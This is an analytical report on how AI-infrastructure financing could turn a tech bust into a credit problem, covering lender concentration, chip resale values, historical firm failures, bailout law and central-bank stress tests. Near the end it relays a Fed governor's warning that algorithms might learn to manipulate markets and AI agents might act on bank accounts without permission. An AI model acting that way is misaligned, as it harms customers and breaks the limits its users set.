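A lender can avoid CoreWeave and Nvidia and still depend on the same few customers. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) traces several deals that look unrelated.

| Investment | Some of the investors | Whose payments support it |
|---|---|---|
| About $27 billion of debt for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana | Pimco's funds, with about $18 billion | Meta |
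| About $12.5 billion of bonds for a campus in El Paso, Texas | Bond investors | Meta |
| Debt for an Oracle data centre | Pimco's funds, with about $10 billion | Oracle |
| A $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave | Funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle; the Canadian pension manager CDPQ | CoreWeave's customers, above all Microsoft |

The two Meta projects have different owners and are in different states, but Schmedders points out that the rating agency S&P gave the debt of both a negative outlook when it gave Meta one. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, estimates that Hyperion has only $1.12 of available cash for every $1 due on its debt, so a drop of about 11 per cent in that cash would leave it unable to pay in full. Such a drop is unlikely as long as Meta stays, because its rent is fixed by contract.

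Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract backing it, so its lenders depend on whatever customers will pay in those last two years.

CoreWeave, Microsoft and Oracle all expect a large amount of income from OpenAI, so lending to all three spreads a lender's risk less than it appears to. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of the $625 billion its business customers had contracted to pay. Microsoft could pay its debts without that income, but the other two might struggle.

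Investors who depend on a single tenant, such as Meta, can read its public accounts, which is far easier than examining the few thousand households behind a mortgage bond. But they lose all of a building's rent if that tenant stops paying, while a lender to thousands of households can count on most of them to pay in an ordinary year.

Schmedders argues that several investments could lose value together even if every tenant pays, because a cut in one company's spending plans would make lenders doubt them all. The autumn of 2026 partly tested this. By mid-November, companies that supply the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion of stock-market value since June. Weak borrowers had to pay much higher interest, but there was no general run on lenders. Pimco easily found buyers for about half of its Meta and Oracle debt by late October, before heavy sales of new bonds pushed prices down. The next large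 seller may have more trouble finding buyers, especially if several funds face withdrawals in the same week.

### What chips and data centres would fetch

In a panic, holders would sell bonds and shares first, because they can do so in minutes. Chips and buildings matter to lenders who have to recover their money after a default. The resale value of a chip depends on how long it can be rented out, and companies disagree about that. Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years. Meta moved to five and a half years in 2025, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the rapid pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic.

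Rents for Nvidia's H100 chip have moved in both directions. The chip rented for about $8 an hour when it was scarce in 2023, and some sellers were offering it for about $2 by late 2024, according to Eugene Cheah's *$2 H100s*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, later found that the rent on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. CoreWeave said in November 2025 that when the first contract on a group of H100s ended, it rented them out again for 95 per cent of the original price. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, but the later rise in rents supports its claim. The chips' value depends on how much computing customers want at the time, and age alone has not made them worthless.

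That dependence is a problem for lenders, because they would seize chips mostly when demand was weak. An H100 rented out all year earns about $20,600 at $2.35 an hour and $14,900 at $1.70. Assuming power, space and staff cost $8,000 a year, the owner's annual income before the cost of the chip drops from $12,600 to $6,900. A 28 per cent fall in rent therefore cuts that income by 45 per cent, and a buyer would pay correspondingly less for the chip.

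Shleifer and Vishny's reasoning suggests that the best buyers would be hyperscalers, which would probably have idle chips in such a slump. They might still buy good used chips at low prices instead of new ones, but Nvidia would then lose sales. *The AI investment race* finds that because AI hardware is specialised, losses from fire sales grow with debt. A lender may also have to share the proceeds from the chips with other lenders. The BIS warned in June that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once, according to Quartz (2026).

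Chip lenders are less exposed to a sudden fire sale than the owners of mortgage bonds were in 2008, because chip loans generally have no daily calls for more collateral. Lenders usually have to wait for a default before they can seize anything, and a bankruptcy court can keep the chips running and earning rent. But the chips may have only five useful years, so they lose value while lenders wait.

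Buildings last longer, but those designed for AI are also specialised. An ordinary rack of servers uses 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of the latest AI chips can use more than 100, according to Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*. AI sites therefore often need liquid cooling and their own electrical substations, which an ordinary tenant would not pay for. A site's grid connection is more useful to other buyers. After the bitcoin miner Core Scientific went bankrupt in 2022, CoreWeave leased several of its sites, largely because they already had power.

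The telecom bust shows how far prices for specialised equipment can fall. After Global Crossing's $12 billion bankruptcy, a Singaporean company bought 61.5 per cent of the reorganised business for $250 million. The cables remained useful for many years, so the new owners could wait for internet traffic to grow. Buyers of used chips could not wait as long, so they would probably demand an even larger discount if they expected the slump to last.

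### Ordinary supply or inflated demand

Suppliers have good reasons to invest in their customers. Car makers lend to people who buy their cars, and nobody takes this as a sign that the demand is false. Frost and colleagues explain that a supplier sees how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, which outside lenders cannot easily observe. A customer may also invest in a supplier to secure something scarce, such as chips or computing. On this view, the companies that know the business best are providing money that less informed lenders would refuse or overcharge for.

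The same arrangement can hide weak demand. Lucent, an American maker of telecom equipment, lent to young companies in the late 1990s so they could buy its products. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million. Lucent knew its customers well and lent anyway, perhaps because each loan also produced a sale. Nvidia has mostly used its profits to buy shares in its customers instead of lending to them, so they don't owe it repayment. The Ohio guarantee brings Nvidia closer to Lucent's position.

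The most direct evidence of real demand is how much customers outside the circle of AI firms and their suppliers pay. Suppose a lab raises $10 from a chip maker and spends $10 on computing. If the lab's customers pay it $12 for the results, the investment only covered the wait for that revenue. If they pay $2, the chip maker's investment funded most of its own sale. Schmedders reports a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Because the technology is changing fast, that forecast could easily be wrong by trillions of dollars in either direction.

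Rising rents for old chips also suggest that demand is real, since idle chips would push rents down. But labs that spend their suppliers' money rent chips too, so high rents are weaker evidence than payments from outside customers. A lab's funding is more reassuring if investors who sell it nothing put in money on the same terms as its suppliers. The evidence is better still if the lab keeps buying as much after a supplier stops funding it. Companies often disclose little about the terms, and outsiders can seldom check any of this for a particular deal. The BIS called these links "a complex web of private arrangements" in a June report quoted by Fortune (2026).

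## When a firm can be allowed to fail

A permitted failure is the collapse of a firm that the authorities could try to rescue but choose not to. Officials who allow one must judge, often over a single weekend, that the firm's owners and lenders can bear the loss and that other firms can take over whatever its customers depended on. Most of these decisions look obvious in hindsight, so it is fairer to compare them by what officials knew at the time.

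### Nine firms in trouble

| Firm | What officials could see | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drexel Burnham Lambert, 1990 | About $3.5 billion of assets; rivals traded the same bonds | No rescue |
| Barings, 1995 | Losses above its capital and still growing; little danger to other banks | No public money; the Dutch bank ING bought it for £1 |
| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | More than $100 billion of assets, hardly any equity, trades with most large dealers | The New York Fed brought its creditors together, and they put in $3.6 billion |
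| Enron, 2001 | $63 billion of assets; other companies could trade gas and electricity | No rescue |
| WorldCom, 2002 | $107 billion of assets; the network could keep running in bankruptcy | No rescue |
| Bear Stearns, March 2008 | Repo lenders leaving; a buyer willing to act if the Federal Reserve shared the risk | Emergency loan and sale |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Repo lenders leaving; six months of warnings; no buyer in time | No rescue of the parent company |
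| AIG, September 2008 | Large banks relied on its protection | Emergency loan of $85 billion |
| Archegos, 2021 | Almost nothing | No rescue; its banks lost more than $10 billion |

Officials have rescued some firms and let others of similar size fail. WorldCom, which went bankrupt, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), which was rescued, had about the same amount of assets, but their creditors had very different rights. American bankruptcy law stops most lenders from seizing assets while a court sorts out the claims, so WorldCom's customers could go on making calls. Repos and most derivatives are exempt from that rule, so LTCM's trading partners could have cancelled their contracts and sold the collateral at once, all in the same few markets.

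Even so, critics doubted that the New York Fed needed to step in. A group that included the investor Warren Buffett had offered to buy LTCM's portfolio, though the offer lapsed within hours. The Federal Reserve lent no money, and the creditors who saved the fund were protecting themselves.

Three years later Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, called the Treasury secretary and compared his company to LTCM. Peter Fisher, the Treasury official who looked into it, had worked on the LTCM rescue at the New York Fed. He concluded that markets could cope without Enron. They did, and rivals soon took over its gas and electricity trading.

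A failed firm is not always replaced so quickly. Drexel had dominated the market for junk bonds, which are bonds sold by companies with weak credit, and sales of new ones almost stopped in the year it failed. Those companies found it harder to borrow, but banks kept operating and payments kept going through. The Bank of England spent a weekend trying to arrange a private rescue of Barings. The attempt failed because no bank would take over the open bets of Nick Leeson, a Barings trader in Singapore, when nobody could say how much more those bets would lose.

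Archegos collapsed before any authority had time to decide whether to let it fail. The firm managed one man's fortune and had built up huge positions in a few companies' shares through contracts with several banks, none of which knew how much the others had financed. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. It survived, but the loss added to a string of scandals that ended with a state-backed takeover two years later.

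### What the law allows

The Federal Reserve normally lends only to banks. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend more widely in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and Congress narrowed that power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

| | In 2008 | Since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can borrow | Any person or company | Users of a broad programme, open to at least five firms under a 2015 rule |
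| Who must agree | Five Federal Reserve governors | The governors and the Treasury secretary |
| Insolvent borrowers | No explicit ban | Banned |
| Collateral | Enough to satisfy the regional Reserve Bank that makes the loan | Enough to protect taxpayers from losses |

The Federal Reserve therefore could not repeat its loan to AIG today. It can still help a whole class of borrowers. In 2020 it bought the bonds of hundreds of large companies, including Apple, through a programme that Congress had backed with money to absorb losses. A similar programme could help a hyperscaler that had trouble borrowing, provided other companies could use it too.

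The same act created orderly liquidation, a way to close a large financial company outside the bankruptcy courts. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the FDIC's board normally have to recommend it. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must then find, among other things, that:

- the company has defaulted or is in danger of doing so
- an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability
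- no private buyer or investor can prevent the default
- liquidation would avoid or reduce the harm

The FDIC then takes over and can borrow from the Treasury to keep essential operations going while it sells or closes the business. Shareholders lose first, the responsible managers lose their jobs, and other large financial firms must cover any shortfall. Regulators have never used the process on a real company. Like the oversight council's powers, it applies only to businesses that are overwhelmingly financial, so an AI lab or a hyperscaler would go through ordinary bankruptcy.

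### Could the Federal Reserve have saved Lehman?

Bernanke, Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008, have all said they had no lawful way to rescue Lehman. In their account, the firm had too little good collateral for the loan it needed, and no buyer was ready to take on its debts as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns. Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the only way to save Lehman "would have been by breaking the law".

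Laurence Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, checked that defence against Lehman's accounts and the records of two official investigations. Lehman reported assets of about $600 billion and debts of $572 billion. Other institutions thought its property and private-equity holdings were overvalued by $15 billion to $30 billion. On those estimates, its true equity was between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion, which put it on the edge of insolvency.

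Ball's main argument is that a firm in that position can still have plenty of collateral. Suppose that every lender who could leave had left at once. Lehman owed about $570 billion, but $115 billion of that was unsecured debt not due for at least a year. It would have needed $455 billion in cash, and repaying its secured lenders would have released assets worth about $570 billion to pledge to the Federal Reserve:

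spare collateral = assets − debts due now = 570 − 455 = 115

The Federal Reserve would have lost money only if those assets had fetched at least a fifth less than their estimated value.

Ball estimates that Lehman would have needed about $88 billion to keep operating for some weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that a lending programme, the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, already accepted as collateral. Officials let Lehman's New York brokerage borrow from the programme, but only against assets that the brokerage had held on the Friday before the bankruptcy, and they refused to lend to its London brokerage. A week later they agreed to lend to the London brokerages of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

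The timing of the legal explanation also counts against it. Ball found no discussion of the legal limits on lending in the surviving records from before the bankruptcy. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that officials declined to commit public money because investors "had had time to take precautionary measures". He first gave the collateral argument on 7 October, and later said he regretted not being more straightforward in September. When the inquiry asked him how large the collateral shortfall was in dollars, he did not give a figure. The New York Fed's chief lawyer told the inquiry that officials had never seriously considered lending to the parent company.

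Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision, although the law gave it to the Federal Reserve. According to Ball, Paulson was swayed by the fierce criticism he had faced for earlier rescues ("I can't be Mr. Bailout") and by an underestimate of the damage, which his colleagues shared.

Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* disputes Ball's case, questioning whether Lehman was solvent, whether officials could lawfully lend to an insolvent firm, and whether a loan would have done much to limit the crisis. Holders of the parent company's bonds eventually recovered less than half of what Lehman owed them, which suggests a larger shortfall than Ball's figures do. But a sudden bankruptcy destroys value, so the recoveries can't show what the assets were worth the day before.

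Whether the Federal Reserve could legally have lent to Lehman depends on the requirement that such loans be "secured to the satisfaction of the Federal Reserve Bank". Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* reproduces an exchange about this wording between the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown and the political scientist Philip Wallach. Conti-Brown calls the idea of a legal barrier "pure spin", because the law left the decision to the Federal Reserve and gave courts no obvious way to review it. Wallach thinks the wording did limit the Federal Reserve, because officials had to believe the collateral was sound and they thought Lehman was deeply insolvent.

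Ball's account of why officials did not lend to Lehman is persuasive. If the law had stopped them, someone would probably have written down a calculation of whether Lehman had enough collateral. The collateral defence is also harder to accept because the Federal Reserve lent to AIG two days later and took as collateral shares in AIG's insurance companies, whose value was very uncertain. It is much less clear whether a loan to Lehman would have prevented the panic. The loan would probably have spared the Reserve Primary Fund, whose loss came from holding Lehman's debt. But AIG had made its own bad investments, and a rescued Lehman would still have owned too much property.

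### Whether the bankruptcy caused the panic

John Taylor (2009), in *The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses*, blames confused policy more than Lehman's bankruptcy. His evidence is the spread between the rate banks charged one another for three-month loans and the expected overnight rate. The spread was about 0.1 percentage points before August 2007 and mostly between 0.5 and 1 over the following year. It rose a little on the Monday Lehman failed, fell slightly on Tuesday, and ended the week not far outside its earlier range.

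The spread began to climb steeply after 23 September, when Bernanke and Paulson asked the Senate for $700 billion. Their draft law was two and a half pages long, did not mention oversight and put few limits on how the Treasury could spend the money. Over the next three weeks the spread rose to about 3.5 points. Taylor thinks investors realised that the government had no worked-out plan and that things were worse than they had believed. In a survey that November, 94 per cent of securities firms and banks complained that the programme lacked clarity.

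Other measures moved sooner than Taylor's spread. Money and Banking's *financial crisis the endgame* dates the worst of the crisis from Lehman's failure, when even short-term loans against good collateral dried up and indicators of financial stress jumped. The run on money market funds also began before the Senate hearing. The spread may have reacted late because it relied on banks' own estimates of what three-month loans would cost, when few banks were making such loans.

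*Over the Cliff* treats Lehman as a key trigger but gives at least as much weight to AIG's collapse, the run on the Reserve Primary Fund and the struggle to get the rescue through Congress. Taylor's explanation overlaps with the one he rejects, because the confusion he blames came partly from officials saving Bear Stearns, letting Lehman fail and then saving AIG. He wanted officials to publish rules for rescues in advance, as the International Monetary Fund had done in 2003 for its loans to countries in crisis.

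### Moral hazard

The main reason to let firms fail is to limit moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for the losses. Moral hazard works largely through lenders. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting each year, and its lenders would lose 60 per cent of their money if it did. They need about 3 percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk (0.05 × 0.6). If they expect the government to rescue the company in four cases out of five, they need only 0.6 points. On $100 billion of debt, the company saves $2.4 billion a year in interest, which gives it a reason to borrow more.

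A rescue that wipes out shareholders and dismisses managers can limit the risk-taking that rescues encourage, but it doesn't make lenders more careful. Investors may also not believe a government that promises never to rescue anyone. Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole showed in *Collective Moral Hazard* (2012) that firms can gain by taking the same risks as their rivals, since the authorities are most likely to help when many firms are in trouble together. Letting one firm fail as a warning does little good if investors expect a rescue when many fail at once.

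Letting a firm fail does less damage if lenders believe this could happen when they set the interest rate on its debt. Lehman's collapse shows how much damage can follow when investors learn this only after seeing a rescue like that of Bear Stearns.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Families had sued the company, saying its chatbots had driven their children to self-harm or suicide. The company told the court that legal costs had contributed to its failure, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*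 (2026).

The company's shareholders and creditors bear the loss. Early investors had already received much of the roughly $2.7 billion that Google paid in 2024 to license the company's technology and hire its founders. The company plans to sell its assets "free and clear" of old claims, as far as the law permits, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The families would then generally have to seek payment from the sale money or insurance, not from the new owner.

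Character.ai warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the platform if no suitable buyer came forward. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million and the sale covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology. State regulators have objected to the sale, and the court plans to hear the case on 7 and 8 December.

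If the judge approves the sale, adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts will not transfer. Anyone who wants to leave can switch to one of many other chatbots. A user attached to one character may not find a substitute, which is a real loss to that person but does not affect lending or payments. A small application company is the easiest kind of AI firm to let fail.

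### A chip-rental firm, a lab and a hyperscaler

If CoreWeave failed, its shareholders and unsecured bondholders would lose first, followed by the lenders with claims on its chips. Its customers might hardly notice at first, because a bankruptcy court would probably keep the chips running, as happened with WorldCom's network. But American law lets a bankrupt company drop contracts it no longer wants. If a customer is paying $1.70 an hour for chips that now rent for $2.35, a new owner might cancel the contract and offer the same chips at the higher price.

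The company's landlords are more exposed. When a bankrupt tenant drops a lease, the law generally limits the landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15 per cent of what remains, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent. A developer owed 10 a year for another 15 years can claim only about 22.5 of the 150, and will probably collect only part of that. If the developer has borrowed 80 against the lease and cannot find another tenant, most of the loss passes to its bank. Before letting such a firm fail, officials would want a list of its landlords and those landlords' lenders.

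If a leading lab such as OpenAI failed, most of its customers could move to a rival. Other labs sell similar models, and many businesses already use more than one. Switching would still mean rewriting instructions, testing the results and retraining staff, which might take a small company days and a bank many months. Microsoft could reduce the disruption, because an October 2025 agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. The computing capacity the failed lab had been renting would also become available to its rivals.

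The lab's investors could absorb a very large loss on their shares. Its suppliers are a harder problem, because Oracle and others have borrowed against the lab's promised payments. The damage to them would depend largely on why the lab failed. If it lost customers to a competitor, the competitor would need the same data centres and could take over the contracts. If customers had stopped paying enough for AI in general, nobody would want the capacity and every supplier would suffer at once. Officials might have to decide whether to intervene before they knew which had happened.

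A hyperscaler's customers would have the most trouble switching providers. Banks, hospitals and governments run their systems on its servers, and leaving can take years. In November 2025, European regulators put the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on a list of 19 technology suppliers critical to the financial sector. The month before, a fault at Amazon's cloud service had disrupted several banks and payment apps for hours.

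A hyperscaler's service can survive even if its shareholders lose everything. A profitable cloud business earns enough to pay its staff and electricity bills, so a court could keep it running while bondholders took over the company. The authorities might have to lend it cash for a few weeks or guarantee its suppliers' bills. They would not need to repay the bonds in full unless the bondholders were banks and insurers that could not bear the loss. Such a failure is a remote possibility for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but officials should have a plan for Oracle because it has heavier debts.

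### The argument over public support

The question became political on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a government "backstop" could help pay for AI infrastructure by making loans cheaper. She withdrew the word within hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But in October the company had asked the White House to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers.

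David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, answered that there would be no federal bailout, though the government did want to make permitting and power generation easier. He wrote that the country had at least five leading AI companies and that others would take the place of any that failed. His argument holds for customers, who could switch to another lab. But letting a lab fail safely also requires that its suppliers and their lenders be able to bear the loss, which he did not address.

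The idea of public ownership then gained support. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the possibility in June. President Trump was still considering it at the start of November, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026). Kyrylenko, writing for a right-wing magazine, objects that government stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington.

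Left-wing opponents of an AI bailout mostly object to who would benefit. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) urge Democrats to refuse to rescue Altman, Elon Musk and the rest of the industry, and argue that refusing could win the party a lasting majority. Matthew Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants policymakers to prepare now for the bailout demands they will face in a crash.

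The most practical proposal is to keep pension funds and other important institutions away from speculative data-centre securities. AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* would do this by forcing them to sell, imposing stricter duties on their managers or requiring more disclosure. A government can refuse a bailout more easily if pensioners are not among the losers. But forced sales could move the securities to insurers or funds that are less able to wait out a slump. Disclosure doesn't carry that risk, and officials would need the information anyway.

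A government might rescue a firm for financial stability or for strategic reasons, and much of this debate conflates the two. A financial stability rescue protects lending and payments. It naturally goes to banks, insurers and funds, and it can end when the panic does. Financial stability is not a reason to save an AI company whose lenders can absorb the loss. A strategic rescue preserves a capability that the government wants for defence or industry, such as chip factories or a leading lab's staff and models. It might be worth considering even if the firm's failure would cost banks nothing.

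In 1971, after Rolls-Royce ran out of money developing a jet engine, the British government let the company go into receivership, then bought the engine business that its air force and many airlines relied on. Lockheed, the American aircraft maker waiting for the engine, also needed help, and Congress guaranteed $250 million of its loans after the Senate approved the plan by one vote. The guarantee kept Lockheed and its lenders going, whereas Britain bought only the part of Rolls-Royce it needed. A government worried about losing a lab's models to a foreign buyer could likewise let the lab fail, buy the models, and leave the creditors to the bankruptcy court.

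Government stakes bought before anything has gone wrong are harder to classify. The American government took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, citing strategic reasons. Buying new shares in an AI lab would give the lab cash and more equity to absorb losses before its lenders did, whereas buying shares from existing investors would give the lab nothing. Either way, the government would lose money if it let the lab fail, and lenders who noticed this would charge the lab less interest for the same risk.

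## Whether 2008 is the right comparison for AI financing

People who worry about an AI bailout usually have 2008 in mind. Some argue that AI losses would spread through lenders as mortgage losses did. Others reply that they would fall on shareholders and on lenders who can wait out the losses. Both sides rely on claims about what made the mortgage losses so damaging.

### The argument that AI losses would spread

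1. *AI companies owe fixed sums, but their revenue is uncertain.* This claim concerns the borrowers' leverage. The political economist Brian Judge stresses the gap between speculative future revenue and debts that companies have already signed for. The claim is weakest for the largest borrowers, since Microsoft or Alphabet could pay from its other businesses.
2. *Many of the investors have borrowed too.* Here the condition is the leverage of those who bear the loss. Tobias Adrian, who runs the IMF's capital markets department, told a conference in Portugal in mid-2026 that his biggest worry was that "there's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors", as ChannelNews reports. This is true of hedge funds and life insurers, but much less so of private-credit funds.
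3. *Outsiders can't tell who would lose.* Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr and the ECB both call AI financing opaque. If promises are hidden and credit grades doubtful, frightened lenders may abandon sound borrowers along with weak ones. But they can only do so quickly if their contracts let them leave, and most lenders to AI projects have committed their money for years.
4. *Many lenders depend on the same few companies.* Schmedders makes this point about shared exposure. The weak step is from losing money together to selling together, because an investor with little debt and no withdrawals to meet can keep what it owns.
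5. *Therefore a large AI loss would make credit scarce for borrowers who have nothing to do with AI.*

If each of the four claims has a 70 per cent chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That probably understates the danger, because the claims tend to become true together. For example, a slump that reveals weak revenue also makes lenders ask what everyone else owns. A crisis also doesn't need all four claims to be true, since Silicon Valley Bank failed without bad loans and even though its accounts were public.

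### The argument that shareholders and patient lenders would absorb them

1. *Shareholders would take most of the loss.* This concerns the size of the loss and the leverage of those who bear it. Hepp's estimates support it, since he expects shares to lose far more than loans. However, some shareholders have borrowed to buy, and others would cut their spending.
2. *Lenders know they may lose money.* Furman argues that wary lenders rarely cause a crisis, which requires debt that people wrongly believe is safe. He is on weaker ground with highly rated project bonds than with the loans to CoreWeave.
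3. *Few lenders could demand their money back at once.* Slok says this of insurers and pension funds, and Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Stress in global private credit markets*, say it of private credit. The condition is funding that lenders can withdraw. The exception is the bank credit lines behind many funds and vehicles, because borrowers can draw on them all at once.
4. *Banks have enough capital to keep lending.* The ECB credits this partly to the reforms that followed 2008. The stress tests behind such claims have assumed a general recession or a slump in software, not one that begins in data centres.
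5. *Customers of a failed AI company could go elsewhere.* David Sacks of the White House relies on this condition, the availability of substitutes. It doesn't help the failed company's suppliers and landlords.
6. *Therefore an AI crash would destroy wealth and reduce investment, while lending and payments continued.*

Both sides can accept that AI shares might fall by half, that CoreWeave might default and that the biggest banks would survive. They mainly disagree about the lenders between AI companies and those banks, such as life insurers that borrow through repo and credit funds that rely on banks. Neither side says much about whether governments could respond as forcefully as they did in 2008.

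### How official judgments changed

Officials became more worried during 2026, but most described a slump in investment or share prices, not a repeat of 2008. Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson (2025) discussed the risks in *AI, the economy, and financial stability* in November 2025, when AI companies still paid for most of their spending from earnings. Treasury Today quotes his warning that if these companies came to need much more debt, their leverage and the possible losses would grow.

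In January 2026, BIS economists still judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate. They saw a tension between the very fast rise in share prices and the more cautious pricing of the same companies' debt.

By June, the BIS was more worried. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) credits AI investment with helping the world economy withstand higher tariffs, but that support could disappear. The report compares the boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom (Crosman, *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*, 2026). Those booms ended when investment fell, "inducing economy-wide recessions" (quoted in Axios, *The AI boom's historical warning*, 2026). In bad scenarios in the BIS's model of the AI race, the whole industry could spend more than it ever earns back, according to Fortune.

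None of the three historical examples is the mortgage crisis. In the headline of *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*, Constantin (2026) says the damage could be as bad as in 2008, a stronger claim than in the passages other reporters quoted. But the BIS was concerned about lending as well as investment. It described AI finance as "increasingly leveraged" in *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* and, according to Wu (2026) in *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*, warned that much of the money came through loosely regulated private credit.

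The BIS returned to the subject in July and October. *AI and the global economy* (2026) points out that AI raises both demand and supply, which makes it harder for central banks to judge whether the economy is overheating. Eren (2026), in *Building AI on credit*, found that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were financing a rising share of the build-out. These arrangements hide commitments much as those of 2007 did, but the earlier ones relied heavily on short-term debt.

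The ECB's language changed more sharply. In May the ECB called private markets "not a systemic concern per se in the euro area". In November it wrote that the rapid move into debt brought to mind "historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles". Lichtenberg draws five resemblances to 2008 from the ECB's analysis:

- obligations that work like debt but do not count as debt
- revenue that comes from a company's own investments in its customers
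- credit grades that bond investors may not believe
- loans that last longer than the assets they paid for
- leverage that is growing outside the banks

The ECB also noted that Alphabet and Amazon report income from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, so a fall in AI valuations would reduce the profits of companies that seem to have other sources of income. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) also reports the ECB's warning that a wave of large share offerings could be a sign of late-stage exuberance, which is a resemblance to 1999 rather than 2007. The ECB's view of banks hardly changed between May and November. It still expected trouble to start elsewhere and reach banks through their links with funds and insurers.

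The Bank of England has been more willing to cite the mortgage crisis. In October 2025 its governor, Andrew Bailey, reminded a House of Lords committee that people had once dismissed subprime lending as too small to be systemic. Two months later the Bank warned that AI companies' growing use of debt would make a fall in their share prices more dangerous for lenders. It also began asking banks and private-market funds how they would act in a severe downturn, and expected to publish the final results in early 2027.

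American officials have mostly asked questions about the risks of AI financing. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, chaired a meeting with outside advisers in May to discuss how to assess its systemic risk. The agenda included the question "Where is the leverage actually sitting?" (New York Fed, 2026). Judge points out that Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, mentioned jobs and inflation but not financial stability when he announced a task force on AI.

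Barr's speech of 16 November covered much more than debt. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists trading programs that might all sell at once, algorithms that might learn to manipulate markets, and AI agents that might act on a bank account without the customer's permission. The 87 per cent of the Federal Reserve's contacts who named AI as a risk were thinking partly of cyberattacks, so their answers are weak evidence that all of them expect trouble from AI loans.

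Governments have less room to respond to a crisis than they had in 2008, as the BIS warned in June. The American government owed investors about 40 per cent of GDP in 2008 and owes about 100 per cent now. The Federal Reserve could also cut interest rates from above 5 per cent to almost zero during the mortgage crisis, whereas in November 2026 the ECB found that the major central banks were raising rates because of inflation. They could reverse course in an emergency, but this would be harder while prices were still rising quickly.

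### What the ECB's stress test covered

Cera and colleagues put numbers on the possible damage to euro area investors in May. Their scenario has three stages.

In the first stage, 10 per cent of ordinary private-credit loans default and lenders lose half of each defaulted loan, so they lose 5 per cent of the total. Among loans to software companies, 30 per cent default and lenders lose 80 per cent of each defaulted loan, or 24 per cent of the total. The second stage applies the same default and loss rates to software companies' high-yield bonds and leveraged loans, the two main kinds of tradable debt from companies with weak credit. In the third stage, investors become fearful, and share prices fall by 30 per cent and high-yield bond prices by 25 per cent.

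The table's totals for insurers and pension funds come from the Financial Times article *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

| Euro area investors | Private credit they hold | As a share of their assets | Loss after all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | €62.5 billion | 0.2 per cent | At most 1.3 per cent of equity |
| Insurers | €211 billion | 2.3 per cent | About 4 per cent of assets |
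| Pension funds | €52 billion | 1.4 per cent | 5 to 6 per cent of assets |

Pension funds would lose far more than the value of all their private credit, so most of their loss must come from falling shares and bonds. If a quarter of their private credit were in software, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would lose about 10 per cent of their private credit in the first stage, or 0.14 per cent of their assets. Nearly all the harm in this test therefore comes from the general fall in prices rather than directly from defaults on private loans.

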